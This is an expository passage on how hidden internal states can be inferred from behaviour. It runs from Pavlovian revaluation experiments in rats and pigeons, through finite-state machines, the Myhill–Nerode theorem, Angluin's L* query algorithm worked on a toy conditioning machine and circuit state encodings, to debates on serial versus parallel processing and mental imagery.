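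In the final test, neither action earned anything. The rats performed less of the action that had originally earned the worthless food, although that action had more recently earned something else. Rescorla had also trained two other actions, rewarding only one in the first stage and only the other in the second. The rats still favoured the one rewarded more recently, so they had not simply forgotten the second stage and gone back to their earlier behaviour. They had kept an association between an action and its earlier reward, even after a different reward replaced it.

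### A state that two signals share

Revaluation shows that the response to a signal depends on the food or shock it predicts. Other evidence, closer to what Turchin wanted to establish with U, suggests that different signals for the same shock share a state. *The erasure of reinstated fear* (Rescorla and Cunningham, 1977) relied on the fact that an extinguished fear can return if the animal receives the shock again without the signal.

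They trained rats to press a lever for food and then measured how much a frightening tone interrupted this. Their measure was

r = A / (A + B),

where A is the rate of lever-pressing during the tone and B is the rate just before it. A value of 0 means that the rat stopped pressing during the tone, and 0.5 means that the tone made no difference. All the rats learned that the tone signalled a shock, and then heard it without shocks until it had little effect. They next received four shocks without any signal. Two groups saw a light twice, without a shock, before the final test with the tone.

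| Earlier experience of the light | Light shown before the test | r at the end of extinction | r for the first test tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light followed by shock | Yes | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Light without shock | Yes | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Light followed by shock | No | 0.44 | 0.18 |

The shocks made the rats much more afraid of the tone again, unless they had just seen a light they feared without a shock following it. A neutral light did not prevent this increase in fear. Yet the feared light had never appeared with the tone, and the rats showed no detectable tendency to confuse the two.

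Rescorla and Cunningham explain this by separating the signal's association with the shock from the representation of the shock itself. Extinction weakens both, and a new shock restores the representation. When a feared signal activates the representation and no shock follows, the representation weakens again, which reduces the response to every signal linked to it. If the tone were linked directly to fear, it is not obvious why presenting only the light would change that link.

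This supports the idea that the routes from the two signals meet before the response, because an event involving one signal changes the effect of the other. It is less clear whether they meet at a representation of the shock or at a more general state of fear, which shocks increase and a signal without a shock reduces. To distinguish between these, an experimenter would need a second frightening event, to test whether the effect is specific to signals for the same event.

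### Responses that survive revaluation

Second-order conditioning, in which one signal comes before another, also raises a problem. Suppose a light comes before food, and in later training a tone comes before the light. If the tone made the rat think of the light, and the light made it think of the food, making the food worthless should weaken the response to the tone. Holland and Rescorla found no such reduction. In their rats, the response to the second-order signal didn't seem to depend on the current value of the food. Training might have linked this signal to the response itself, or to an excited state that the other signal had produced.

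Second-order conditioning does not always have this result. Rescorla described an experiment with pigeons in which a red light and a striped light had each signalled food. One new signal then came before a disc that combined the two lights, and another came before the red light on some trials and the striped light on others. The pigeons pecked both new signals about equally often. Next, without showing either new signal, the experimenters gave some birds food after the combined disc but not after the separate lights, and gave other birds food only after the separate lights.

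When the new signals returned, the birds' pecking depended on the latest value of what each signal had originally preceded, which was the combination for one and the separate lights for the other. So the birds had learned different things about the two signals, even though they had pecked the same amount for both. A second-order signal can therefore activate a detailed representation of the event that follows it, even if the food itself plays a smaller part.

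First-order signals usually continue to produce some responses too. In many of Holland's experiments, rats ate almost none of the food after it had made them ill, but they still went to the food cup often when they heard its signal. Researchers commonly suppose that the treatment did not completely devalue the food under the test conditions. Holland has questioned whether this explanation is justified, because a stimulus-response association would also produce the remaining responses. An animal could have both kinds of association, with the treatment affecting only one.

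The effect of revaluation depends on which response is measured. Holland and Joseph Straub found in 1979 that picking up a pellet was more sensitive to revaluation than approaching the cup. The method of revaluation also mattered. Pairing food with illness reduced visits to the cup more than pairing it with rotation did, but rotation had more effect on rearing at a light and startling at a sound. Satiation had an intermediate effect on both kinds of behaviour. It would be difficult to explain these results with a single representation that has a single value, because the order of the treatments depends on the response.

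Some effects of a signal don't seem to change with the food's value. In 2004 Holland trained rats with two signals, two foods and two actions that earned the foods. After illness made one food unattractive, rats performed the action that earned it less often overall, and the signal for that food produced fewer visits to the food cup. But the signal still increased the action as much as before. John Parkinson and colleagues reported a similar result in 2005. After repeated tests, a signal for devalued food no longer produced its usual response, but rats still worked to obtain the signal itself.

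These results show that the same signal can produce one response that depends on the food's current value and another that does not, so an experimenter can't classify a whole animal as having learned one kind of association. U could therefore include the food for one response and omit it for the other, which is hard to represent with one point in a diagram.

### Early and late places in one chain

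The amount of training also affects which parts of the food representation a signal can activate. Holland demonstrated this in a 1981 experiment in which rats heard, for example, a tone before wintergreen-flavoured sugar and a noise before peppermint-flavoured sugar. Later, the rats heard one of these sounds without food and were then made ill. Afterwards they were less willing to eat the flavour that the sound had signalled, although they hadn't tasted it on the day they became ill.

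This aversion appeared when rats had received 16 to 24 pairings of the sound with the food, but not after 40 or more. Yet making the food itself unattractive reduced the response to its signal even after 160 pairings. The signal was still connected to the food, but it no longer acted enough like the taste for the rat to associate that taste with illness.

In 2008 Holland, Lasseter and Agarwal found the same change in rats' mouth movements. For each rat, they paired one signal with sugar solution 16 times and another 112 times. The signal with 16 pairings made rats react as if they were tasting the solution, and these reactions changed when the solution became unattractive. After 112 pairings, the signal no longer produced such reactions. But visits to the cup and simple licking still depended on how attractive the solution was after either amount of training.

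Holland suggested that a signal at first activates some of the same processing that tasting food normally does, but with more training activates only later steps, which still include information about the food and its worth. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had made a similar distinction in 1967 between a hallucination, which includes the sensory experience of something absent, and an image, which carries information about it without that experience.

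This also changes the question of whether an association is stimulus-stimulus or stimulus-response. Food sets off a series of processes in an animal, from the detection of taste to movements or secretions. Spence and Holland both drew diagrams in which a signal could become linked to different points in this series. Psychologists call a link near the beginning stimulus-stimulus and a link near the end stimulus-response, but there is no obvious point in the middle that separates the two.

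Revaluation helps to establish the order of these processes. If making food unattractive changes the response to its signal, the signal's route must join the series before the animal's current evaluation of the food takes effect. If the signal also produces reactions suited to the food's taste, its route probably joins earlier still. This is the order of steps in a process, and two successive steps could occur in different parts of the brain or in the same cells at different times. The tests can therefore show that U depends on a particular food and its current value, but not where in the dog this happens.

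## Building states from input and output records

Revaluation doesn't show how many hidden states an animal has, or when two animals are in the same one. Turchin's definitions don't help, since they allow any grouping of states. Under a stricter rule from the mathematical theory of machines, two animals are in the same state if no future treatment, however long, would make them behave differently. Given a complete record of behaviour, this rule fixes the number of states and every transition between them.

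### Equivalent histories

A finite-state machine has finitely many states, and it moves in steps. At each step, the present state and the input fix both the output and the next state:

y = f(s, x)

s′ = g(s, x)

The first equation underlies the argument that training leaves a lasting state. The second describes how that state changes, with s′ as the next state. Staddon's *Operant Behavior*, a chapter of a textbook on animal learning, describes animals with the same two functions, written as tables. One table lists the response to each stimulus in each state, and the other lists the state that follows. Real animals don't change in steps, but Staddon points out that a stepwise system with enough states can approximate a continuous one as closely as needed.

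An observer can't see s and has to construct it from the record. A history is the sequence of inputs so far. Two histories are equivalent if every further sequence of inputs would produce the same outputs after either one. A matching next output isn't enough. If two dogs' responses have been extinguished but would recover at different speeds, the dogs' histories aren't equivalent, even if neither dog responds now.

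Staddon explains the idea with a thought experiment. An experimenter has an unlimited supply of identical copies of an animal, gives each copy a different endless sequence of stimuli, and then sorts the records. If the sequences abc, acb, abb and acc all lead to the same responses, whatever stimuli come afterwards, it is natural to say that these four histories put the animal in the same state. For Staddon, positing a state is just a way of summarising such a group of histories. He finds it hard to see why strict behaviourists object to states, because they already define a stimulus or a response as a class of events, and a state is a class of histories.

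Even a single-celled animal's response to a stimulus can depend on its history. In 1906 the zoologist H. S. Jennings described how *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped pond animal that lives in a tube, reacts to a cloud of carmine, a mildly irritating dye. It first bends away. If the dye keeps coming, it briefly reverses the current that draws in its food, and then it contracts into its tube. When it comes out and meets the dye again, it contracts at once, skipping the earlier reactions. The stimulus is the same as at the beginning, so the animal must be in a different state. After 24 hours, Staddon says, the same animal would almost certainly start again by bending. For *Stentor*, "carmine, followed by a day's rest" is therefore more or less equivalent to no carmine at all. By contrast, a cat that has learned to escape from a box still escapes faster a week later than it did on its first attempt.

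### Why the smallest machine is unique

John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved the central result in the late 1950s for machines that only accept or reject a sequence. In the version for machines with outputs, if the possible histories fall into finitely many classes of equivalent histories, those classes are the states of a machine that reproduces the behaviour. No machine with fewer states can reproduce it, and any other machine that does so with the same number of states is the same machine with its states renamed.

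The proof begins by building the machine, which starts in the class of the empty history. Let [u] denote the class containing the history u. When an input x arrives, the machine moves from [u] to [ux], the class containing u followed by x, and gives the output the animal would give to x after u. This works only if it doesn't matter which history represents the class. If u and v are equivalent, x gets the same output after both. The histories ux and vx are also equivalent, because any later difference between them would already have put u and v in different classes.

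No smaller machine can produce the same behaviour. If two histories leave a machine with this behaviour in the same state, it will respond identically to any later inputs, so the histories are equivalent. Histories from different classes must therefore lead to different states. If the machine has exactly as many states as there are classes, each state corresponds to one class and the behaviour determines its outputs and transitions, so two machines of this size can differ only in the names of their states.

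Some behaviour cannot be produced by a machine with a finite number of states. For example, a dog might salivate at a whistle only as long as it has heard more whistles with food than without. A dog that has had three pairings and a dog that has had four will both salivate at the next whistle, but after three whistles without food, only the second still will. Any two different numbers of pairings can be distinguished this way, so the dog's possible histories fall into infinitely many classes.

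### A conditioning machine with five states

A small example shows how much we can infer with the rule from a record of whistles and saliva. The machine's two inputs are w, a whistle alone, and p, a whistle followed by food. The output is 1 if the animal salivates during the whistle and 0 if it doesn't. A new animal starts in state N0.

| State | Description | Saliva during whistle | Next state after w | Next state after p |
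|---|---|---|---|---|
| N0 | Naive | 0 | N0 | N1 |
| N1 | One recent pairing | 0 | N0 | C0 |
| C0 | Conditioned | 1 | C1 | C0 |
| C1 | Conditioned, one whistle without food | 1 | E | C0 |
| E | Extinguished | 0 | E | C0 |

In each state, w and p have the same output, because the animal hears the whistle before it can know whether food will follow. A naive animal needs two pairings in a row before it salivates. A conditioned animal stops salivating after two whistles without food.

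We can check whether all five states are necessary by comparing their outputs over longer and longer tests. One trial separates C0 and C1, which give 1, from N0, N1 and E, which give 0. With two trials, w then w gives 1, 1 from C0 but 1, 0 from C1. The test p then w separates N0, the naive animal, from N1 and E. N0 gives 0, 0 because one pairing takes it only to N1, while N1 and E both give 0, 1. So a naive animal and an extinguished one respond the same way on the next trial, whichever type it is, but respond differently on the trial after a single pairing.

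N1 and E are harder to separate. A pairing (p) takes both to C0, so any test that starts with p will fail. The test w, p, w, where w is a whistle, separates them. From N1, the first whistle leads to N0, the pairing leads back to N1, and the last whistle produces no salivation, so the outputs are 0, 0, 0. From E, the first whistle leaves the state unchanged, the pairing leads to C0, and the last whistle produces salivation, so the outputs are 0, 0, 1.

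This distinction depends entirely on one entry in the table. If a whistle alone left the animal in N1, the rows for N1 and E would be identical apart from their own names, and no test could separate the two states. The minimal machine would then have four states, and an animal that had experienced one pairing would be in the same state as one that had been through conditioning and extinction.

The machine is a toy, but it reflects Pavlov's conclusion that extinction doesn't return an animal to where it began. Staddon gives the example of an animal that has stopped pressing a lever because pressing no longer earns food. A single delivery of food in the familiar setting immediately restores the old pattern. James Kehoe and his colleagues found in 1992 that rabbits relearned an eyelid response much faster than they had first learned it. But Mark Bouton reported in 1986 that rats relearned a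 fear slowly after a long course of extinction. A machine for those rats would need several pairings to get from E to C0 instead of one. Either result would separate naive animals from extinguished ones, since the rule depends only on whether their later behaviour differs.

The toy machine also has no input for a pause, so its response cannot recover with rest as a real animal's can. Further whistles leave it in E, although Pavlov found that whistles after salivation has stopped make recovery slower. A more realistic machine would need several extinguished states instead of one.

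Adding an input can change the number of states needed even if nothing about the animal has changed. The food-state and direct-link systems, which gave the same record of whistles and meals, each need only two states, with the switch off or on. If the experimenter can also make the food permanently unattractive, the direct-link system needs four states, because its response to the whistle still depends on the switch after the food becomes unattractive. The food-state system needs only three, because once the food is unattractive it never salivates again, whatever the position of the switch.

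Turchin's U does not satisfy the rule if it is meant as a single state of the whole dog. A dog that has just received food and a dog that has just heard the whistle alone will not behave the same way from then on, because the whistle alone moves a dog towards extinction of the learned response and food does not. The record in the table also has only one step per trial, so it could not show U, which begins and ends within a trial.

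### What experiments on a machine can settle

In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore asked what an experimenter can learn without an endless supply of identical subjects, such as identical dogs. His experimenter can only choose a machine's inputs and observe its outputs. The outputs of Moore's machines depend only on the present state, as the conditioning machine's do.

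In the simplest case, the experimenter has the complete table and wants to know which state the machine was in at the start. Moore showed that this can be impossible with only one copy of the machine, even if each pair of states has a test that tells them apart. He compared the result to the uncertainty principle in physics, because the experiment destroys the information it is meant to find.

The conditioning machine is an example. Suppose an animal's past is unknown. If the first trial is w, an animal in N0 or N1 gives 0 and ends up in N0, so no later trial can reveal which of the two states it started in. If the first trial is p, an animal in N1 or E gives 0 and ends up in C0. Every experiment has to start with w or p, so every experiment leaves at least one pair of starting states that can't be told apart.

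Two copies in the same starting state are enough. The experimenter gives one copy the inputs p, w and the other the inputs w, p, w. The first test separates N0 from the other two silent states. The second separates N1 from E. It also separates C0 from C1, which output 1, 1, 1 and 1, 0, 1 respectively.

Finding out what state the animal is in now is much easier. Two pairings in a row take the animal to C0 from any of the five states, so the experimenter then knows its present state without having learned anything about the past.

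The problem is harder when the experimenter doesn't have the table. Moore showed that no finite experiment can then identify the machine, because some other machine would have given the same outputs so far and would behave differently later. An animal that has ignored a thousand whistles could be in a state like E, or it could contain a counter that makes it salivate at the next one. A longer experiment rules out only the counters that would have triggered before it ended.

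If a machine has n states, a test of n − 1 trials is always long enough to separate any two that behave differently. We can show this by grouping the states by what they do over one trial, then over two, and so on. Each extra trial splits at least one group until a trial splits none, and after that no longer test will split any. Unless all the states behave alike forever, there are at least two groups after one trial. There can't be more than n groups, so at most n − 2 further trials can split them. In the conditioning machine, the limit is four trials, and three were enough.

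The same argument applies to two different machines with at most n states each. Together they have at most 2n states, so if they ever respond differently when run from their starting states, they will do so in some test of 2n − 1 trials. For five states, this means nine trials, and there are 512 possible sequences of nine whistles and pairings. An experimenter who knew that naive dogs were identical and had no more than five states could therefore identify the machine by testing 512 dogs, each with a different sequence. Without the limit on states, the same records would fit infinitely many machines.

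The experimenter needs fresh dogs because the table has no way back to N0 or N1 from the other three states. Someone with a single conditioned dog could test it forever without seeing how a naive dog learns. Moore showed that an experimenter can identify a machine from one copy if every state can be reached from every other and the number of states has a known limit. The experiment can still be extremely long, because some machines, like a combination lock, behave distinctively only after one particular sequence of inputs.

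Staddon describes two ways that laboratory researchers make do without identical copies of an animal. They may give different histories to different groups and assume that the animals were essentially the same to begin with, or they may use the same animal repeatedly and assume that what happened in between had little effect. Neither assumption can be proved. Repeating a control treatment partly checks the second, but an animal can behave similarly on two occasions without having returned to the same state. For example, a dog tested before conditioning and again after extinction would pass this check, even though its state had changed.

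### Learning the machine by asking questions

Testing every sequence up to some length wastes most of the tests. Dana Angluin (1987), in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, showed that a learner can do far better by choosing each question based on earlier answers. Her algorithm, L*, uses two types of question. In a membership query, the learner asks about one sequence. For the conditioning machine, it would ask whether the animal salivates at the next whistle after a particular history. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole machine and asks whether it is right. If it isn't, the reply includes a counterexample, a history for which the proposed machine gives the wrong answer.

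*Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of University of Oxford lecture notes, presents a later version of the algorithm. The learner keeps a list of histories, which serve as the states found so far, and a list of tests, which are further inputs used to tell the histories apart. Two histories look the same if the animal gives the same answer after every test on the list, and no two listed histories may look the same. Before proposing a machine, the learner also checks that adding any single input to any listed history produces a history that looks the same as one on the list. If it doesn't, the learner adds the new history to the list.

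On the conditioning machine, the algorithm runs as follows. Each test ends with a whistle, and the empty test is just that whistle.

1. The learner begins with the empty history and the empty test. A naive animal doesn't salivate at the next whistle, and nor does an animal that has had one w or one p. All three look the same, so the learner proposes a machine with one state that never salivates. The counterexample is p, p, after which a real animal does salivate.
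2. The learner goes through the counterexample to find where the proposed machine went wrong. It had treated an animal after one p as if it were naive, but another p makes only one of them salivate. The learner adds the history p and the test p. It then finds that p, p looks like neither listed history and adds that too. The new machine has three states and learns correctly, but it never extinguishes. The counterexample is p, p, w, w.
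3. This time the mistake was to treat p, p, w as the same as p, p. One more whistle alone separates them, so the learner adds the history p, p, w and the test w. The proposed machine now has four states and does extinguish. But it puts the extinguished animal in the same state as an animal with one pairing, because no test on the list separates N1 from E.
4. The counterexample is p, p, w, w, w, p. After this history the real animal salivates at the next whistle, while the proposed machine does not. The learner adds p, p, w, w as a history and w, p as a test. The machine it proposes has five states and is correct.

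The final lists contain five histories and four tests. Each entry in the table shows whether the animal salivates at the whistle that follows the history and the test.

| History | State | No further input | After p | After w | After w, p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | N0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| p | N1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| p, p | C0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| p, p, w | C1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| p, p, w, w | E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

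No two rows are the same, so the learner needs all five states. N1 and E differ only in the last column, which the learner added only because the third machine failed.

The algorithm finishes if the behaviour has a finite machine. Two histories that look different must lead to different states, so the list cannot have more entries than the minimal machine has states. Each counterexample adds at least one history, so a minimal machine with m states needs at most m equivalence queries. With k inputs, filling in the table takes at most m²(1 + k) membership queries, which is 75 for the conditioning machine. Finding the mistake in a counterexample of length n takes about log₂ n more queries, because the learner can repeatedly halve the part of the sequence that contains it. The total for the conditioning machine is under 90, compared with the 512 dogs needed to try everything.

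Angluin's original version reaches the same result but manages the table slightly differently. *Learning Automata* (2024) explains that the table may contain two histories with identical rows, so the learner must also check that the rows stay identical after one more input. If they don't, it adds a test that separates them. In *Active Automata Learning*, Vaandrager (2021) describes L* as approaching the true classes of equivalent histories by refinement, starting with too many histories treated as equivalent and splitting them as evidence comes in. His own algorithm, L#, instead looks for apartness, meaning positive evidence that two histories lead to different states.

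Equivalence queries are the weak point when the machine is an animal or a device that nobody understands. A teacher who already had the correct machine could answer them, but then the learner would be unnecessary. *Introduction to Active Automata Learning from a Practical Perspective* describes active learning as alternating between exploration, which builds a proposed machine, and testing, which compares it with the real system. Testing can easily miss mistakes. The four-state machine in step 3 agrees with the real one on every history of up to five trials, and only one of the 64 six-trial histories exposes its mistake. An experimenter who picked six-trial histories at random would usually need dozens of dogs to find it. Membership queries alone can't solve this problem, since infinitely many machines agree with any finite set of answers.

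### When the same state can give different outputs

Animals don't always respond the same way to the same inputs, so the definition of equivalent histories has to compare probabilities. Two histories are equivalent if any further sequence of inputs gives the same probability of each possible sequence of outputs after both. A history must include past outputs as well as inputs, because the outputs provide information about the hidden state that the inputs don't.

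In 2001, Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh turned this into a way of representing states, which they called predictive state representations. The state is a short list of predictions about what would happen in particular tests, chosen so that the probability of any other future can be calculated from those predictions. The representation refers only to things an observer could see, not to hidden states.

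For example, suppose half the dogs in a kennel have had training. A trained dog salivates at nine whistles in ten and an untrained dog at one in ten, and for simplicity the whistles themselves change nothing. An observer picks a dog without knowing which kind it is. Let q be the probability that it salivates at the next whistle, which starts at 0.5. After each whistle, the observer can update q directly:

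- if the dog salivated, the new value is 1 − 0.09/q;
- if it didn't, the new value is 0.09/(1 − q).

One response raises q from 0.5 to 0.82, and a failure to respond then returns it to 0.5, so "wet, then dry" is equivalent to no whistles. The formulas don't refer to training, although the observer could have derived them by calculating the probability that the dog had been trained.

In this example each dog is in one of two hidden states, but there are infinitely many classes of equivalent histories, because each extra response moves q to a new value closer to 0.9. Each class corresponds to a different prediction that an observer might have reason to make, and there can be many more such predictions than states in the dog. The numbers of classes and states are equal in the minimal deterministic machine, where the observer can work out the state exactly from the starting state and the inputs.

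In *The Dynamics of Conditioning and Extinction* (2009), Peter Killeen, Federico Sanabria and Igor Dolgov modelled conditioning in pigeons with a hidden state that changes by chance. The pigeons saw a signal that was only sometimes followed by food, and pecked at it in irregular bouts. In the model, a bird moves into and out of a responding state, and pecks only while in that state. Events on the previous trial, including whether there was food and whether the bird pecked, affect the chance that it will respond on the next. The model correctly predicted that pecking could level off above zero in a long period without food. Its learning curve was also more jagged, and more accurate, when they used the actual record of which trials had food instead of only the average probability of food. This is a good reason to keep the order of events in a record, as the definition of equivalent histories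 requires.

### Observers who cannot run every test

All these definitions assume an observer who could in principle try any sequence of inputs. Nixon (2026), in *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, drops this assumption. The system is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which a hidden state changes with probabilities that depend on the observer's actions, and the observations depend on that state. The observers are small controllers with a limited number of memory states and steps, and they choose each action based on what they remember. These controllers can react to what they see, unlike the tests in a predictive state representation, which are fixed in advance.

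Two histories of the same length are equivalent for a set of controllers if, for every controller in the set, the distribution of future observations is the same after either history. Nixon proves a version of the Myhill–Nerode result, showing that the equivalence classes form the smallest history-based model that reproduces everything the controllers can observe, and that this model is unique up to renaming. Removing controllers from the set can merge classes but not split them.

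For example, an experimenter might always give the conditioning machine the same kind of trial, either all whistles or all pairings. Starting from either N1 or E, all whistles produce silence, and all pairings produce one silent trial and then saliva every time. This experimenter would report four states, making the same mistake as the learner in step 3.

The experimenter can correct it by tossing a coin before each trial, which requires no memory. The outputs 0, 0, 1 then appear a quarter of the time from E, when the coin gives a whistle and then a pairing, but never from N1. Nixon's paper includes an artificial example with the same feature, in which a memoryless controller that acts at random separates two histories that no memoryless controller with a fixed action can.

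An experimenter who could only sound the whistle would do worse still and find three states, with N0, N1 and E merged into one. That model predicts whistle-only trials perfectly but can't predict the effect of a pairing, which takes N0 to one state and N1 and E to another. Nixon's proof sketch relies on the set containing a controller that repeats each available action, so the theorem seems safest when the observers can at least try every action once. The paper's procedure for finding the exact classes takes time that grows exponentially with the number of steps the observers can take, and Nixon leaves open whether a faster one exists.

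## Why the same behaviour fits many wirings

A complete record of behaviour determines the minimal machine, but not what it is made of. An engineer building the five-state conditioning machine has to store its current state in physical parts, and even the simplest parts allow thousands of ways to do that.

Suppose that each part is an element that can be on or off. Two elements have only four joint settings, so five states need at least three elements, which have eight. The engineer can give the naive state N0 any of the eight settings, N1 any of the remaining seven, and so on, which makes

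8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 6,720

possible encodings. The University of Maryland's *Digital Logic Design*, a set of lecture notes, gives the general formula for s states and p elements as (2ᵖ)! / (2ᵖ − s)!. Engineers care which encoding they choose because some cost more to build than others.

Many of the 6,720 are the same circuit under different names. There are 6 ways to relabel three elements and 8 ways to swap "on" and "off" among them, so the count includes each circuit 48 times, and only 140 are distinct. Whether swapped versions should count as the same circuit depends on the hardware. Rhyne and Noe, in *On the Number of Distinct State Assignments for a Sequential Machine*, point out that with one common type of memory element, swapping on and off can change the cost of the circuit that controls it.

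### Two circuits for the conditioning machine

The table shows two of the 140 encodings, with 1 for on and 0 for off. Element S drives the salivary gland in the first circuit, and element B drives it in the second.

| State | Saliva during whistle | First circuit (K, P, S) | Second circuit (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| N0, naive | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| N1, one recent pairing | 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
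| C0, conditioned | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C1, conditioned, one whistle without food | 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| E, extinguished | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

The elements change at the end of each trial. In the first circuit, P records whether the trial was a pairing. K turns on if the trial was a pairing and P was already on, and then stays on permanently. S turns on if at least two of three things are true: the trial was a pairing, K was on, and P was on. Otherwise S turns off.

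The second circuit follows different rules. After a pairing, only C is on if all three elements were off before, and only B is on if any was on. After a whistle without food, A is on if it was on before or if B and C both were. B and C are both on if B was on and C was off; otherwise both are off.

Two pairings followed by two whistles take the first circuit through 000, 010, 111, 101 and 100, and the second through 000, 001, 010, 011 and 100, which is 0 to 4 in binary. The outputs match at every step, and would for any other sequence of trials.

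But the connections are very different. The first circuit needs only four: from P to K, from K back to itself, and from K and P to S. The second circuit needs all nine possible connections, because each element's next setting depends on all three elements, including itself.

An experimenter who can control individual elements inside the animal can tell the circuits apart. Suppose she switches off the element that drives the gland, keeps it off during ten pairings, releases it, and then sounds the whistle without food. In the first circuit, K and P have changed normally, so S comes on after the first whistle and the animal salivates at the second. In the second circuit, B is part of the memory as well as driving the gland. While B was held off, the circuit alternated between the settings for N0 and N1, so the animal does not salivate.

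Both circuits use one setting for each state, but a circuit can have more settings than states. If an engineer replaces S with an element F that copies P's previous setting, and lets the gland secrete when K is on together with P or F, the behaviour stays the same. This circuit uses seven settings, including two for naive animals and two for conditioned animals in state C0. No sequence of whistles and pairings can tell the two naive settings apart, or the two C0 settings. Seoul National University's *Working with Finite State Machines* gives a simpler example, a circuit that checks whether it has received an odd number of ones. A version with an extra state gives the same output for every input but needs a different implementation.

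Larger circuits allow far more encodings. The University of Washington's *Sequential Logic Examples* lists 24 encodings of four states with two elements, 1,680 with three and 43,680 with four. For the five-state machine, adding a fourth element raises the number from 6,720 to 524,160. An "element" could also be one cell or ten thousand cells acting together.

Systems that organise their work differently can also produce the same behaviour. Turchin suggested two ways to carry out a plan with many subordinate goals. A single comparison block could work through the plan while other parts changed its goal, or many comparison blocks, each with its own goal, could take control in turn.

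### One at a time or all at once

Psychologists ran into the same problem when they asked whether people carry out mental operations serially, one after another, or in parallel. In 1966 Saul Sternberg asked people to remember a short list of digits and then decide whether a further digit had been on it. Each extra digit on the list added about 38 milliseconds to their response time. Sternberg concluded from this that people compare the new digit with the remembered ones one by one.

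Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, explains why response times that rise in a straight line with the number of items don't prove that a search is serial. Sternberg had ruled out only parallel searches in which the time to process each item doesn't depend on how many others there are. A parallel search with limited capacity, which slows down on each item as the number of items grows, can produce the same straight line.

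A numerical example shows how exact the mimicry can be. Suppose each comparison in a serial search takes 40 milliseconds on average, and its chance of finishing in the next instant doesn't depend on how long it has already run. Four comparisons then take 160 milliseconds on average.

Now suppose a parallel search works on all four items at once, dividing a total capacity of 25 completions per second equally among the unfinished items. Each item starts at 6.25 completions per second, so the first one finishes after an average of 1/(4 × 6.25) seconds, or 40 milliseconds. The remaining three then share the capacity at 8.33 completions per second each, and the next one finishes after another 40 milliseconds on average. The last two each add another 40 milliseconds on average. The average total is again 160 milliseconds, and since every gap between completions has the same distribution in both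 searches, the entire distribution of total times is identical.

If each item instead kept a rate of 25 completions per second, however many items there were, the average time to finish them all would be 40, 60, 73 and 83 milliseconds for one to four items. Each extra item adds less time, so Sternberg's straight line was evidence against a fixed rate per item.

Townsend complains that researchers kept treating a straight-line rise in response time with the number of items as a sign of serial search decades after theorists had shown this was a mistake. A flat line is much better evidence for parallel processing than a rising line is for serial processing. He also warns that a parallel machine made of wires or neurons works differently from a serial one from moment to moment, even if their equations for a particular experiment match.

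### Experiments that narrow the choice

Better experiments can exclude some of these models. In 1969, Sternberg published a method that involves making two parts of a task harder, first separately and then together. If the parts run one after the other and each change affects only one part, the delay from making both changes should equal the sum of the separate delays. Townsend and others later proved what results to expect from several other arrangements.

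For example, suppose that processes A and B each take 100 milliseconds on average when easy and 300 when hard, and that their durations are independent and distributed as above. If their average durations are a and b, the first to finish takes ab/(a + b) on average, so we can calculate the times for each arrangement.

| A | B | One after the other | Together, both must finish | Together, either is enough |
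|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Easy | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| Hard | Easy | 400 | 325 | 75 |
| Easy | Hard | 400 | 325 | 75 |
| Hard | Hard | 600 | 450 | 150 |

In the serial arrangement, each change adds 200 milliseconds and together they add 400. When both parallel processes must finish, each change adds 175 milliseconds, but together they add only 300, less than the sum of their separate effects. When either process is enough, each change adds 25 milliseconds and together they add 100, more than that sum.

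Another test is to show people several targets when one would be enough for a response. A serial search should take the same time with two targets as with one, because it ends after the first item either way, while a parallel search usually gets faster. But the shared-capacity search in the example above would still take 40 milliseconds to find its first target, so its results would again look serial. White (2026) used this test with written words. When people had to detect a colour, a second target sped them up, which rules out the standard serial model. When they had to judge the words' meaning, a second target slowed them down, which fits both the standard serial model and some parallel models with limited capacity.

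Experimenters can also control how long the items are visible. If five items appear together for 200 milliseconds, a serial process has about 40 milliseconds for each, while a parallel process has the full 200. Showing the items one after another for 200 milliseconds each should therefore help a serial process a lot and a parallel process hardly at all. Townsend reports that two early experiments of this kind supported parallel processing, but notes that even this test cannot rule out some models.

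All these methods need assumptions, particularly that each manipulation affects only the process it is meant to affect. Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011) add in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models* that researchers often confuse the arrangement of processes with three other properties: when processing stops, whether the processes influence one another, and how much capacity they have. An experiment that does not account for these properties may be measuring one of them instead of the arrangement.

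### Pictures and sentences in the head

The psychologist John Anderson made a more general argument about mental images. In 1978, Stephen Kosslyn and his colleagues showed that when people imagine a map and shift their attention from one place on it to another, they take longer if the places are further apart. This suggests that people scan something like a picture. Other psychologists thought that the mind stores only descriptions, made of sentence-like statements. The dispute was about these hypothetical representations rather than the experience of having an image. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* distinguishes these two senses of the term.

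Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone could not settle this. A representation produces behaviour only together with the processes that act on it, so a theorist can change the representation and adjust the processes to compensate. Let f translate each picture into a description, without losing any distinctions, and let T be an operation on pictures, such as rotating one slightly. The matching operation on descriptions is to translate back into a picture, apply T, and translate the result into a description:

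T′ = f T f⁻¹

The two theories then go through corresponding states and produce the same behaviour. A theorist can leave out the conversion to pictures and back if a direct operation on descriptions has the same effect. For instance, suppose one theory says that an imagined shape turns through 90 degrees in one-degree steps. The other could say that a description contains the line "angle = 90" and a process subtracts one from it 90 times. If each step takes the same time in both theories, they also predict the same response times.

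Anderson thought that decisive physiological evidence could settle the question, and that theorists could meanwhile prefer the simpler or more efficient theory. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem did not support his conclusions. Among other things, he disputed the assumption that an invertible function relates the states of rival theories. A description can place a cup next to a plate without specifying the side, but an ordinary picture has to show the cup on a particular side. Several pictures then correspond to one description, so the function has no inverse. Hayes-Roth also denied that two theories are equally credible just because one can account for data that support the other.

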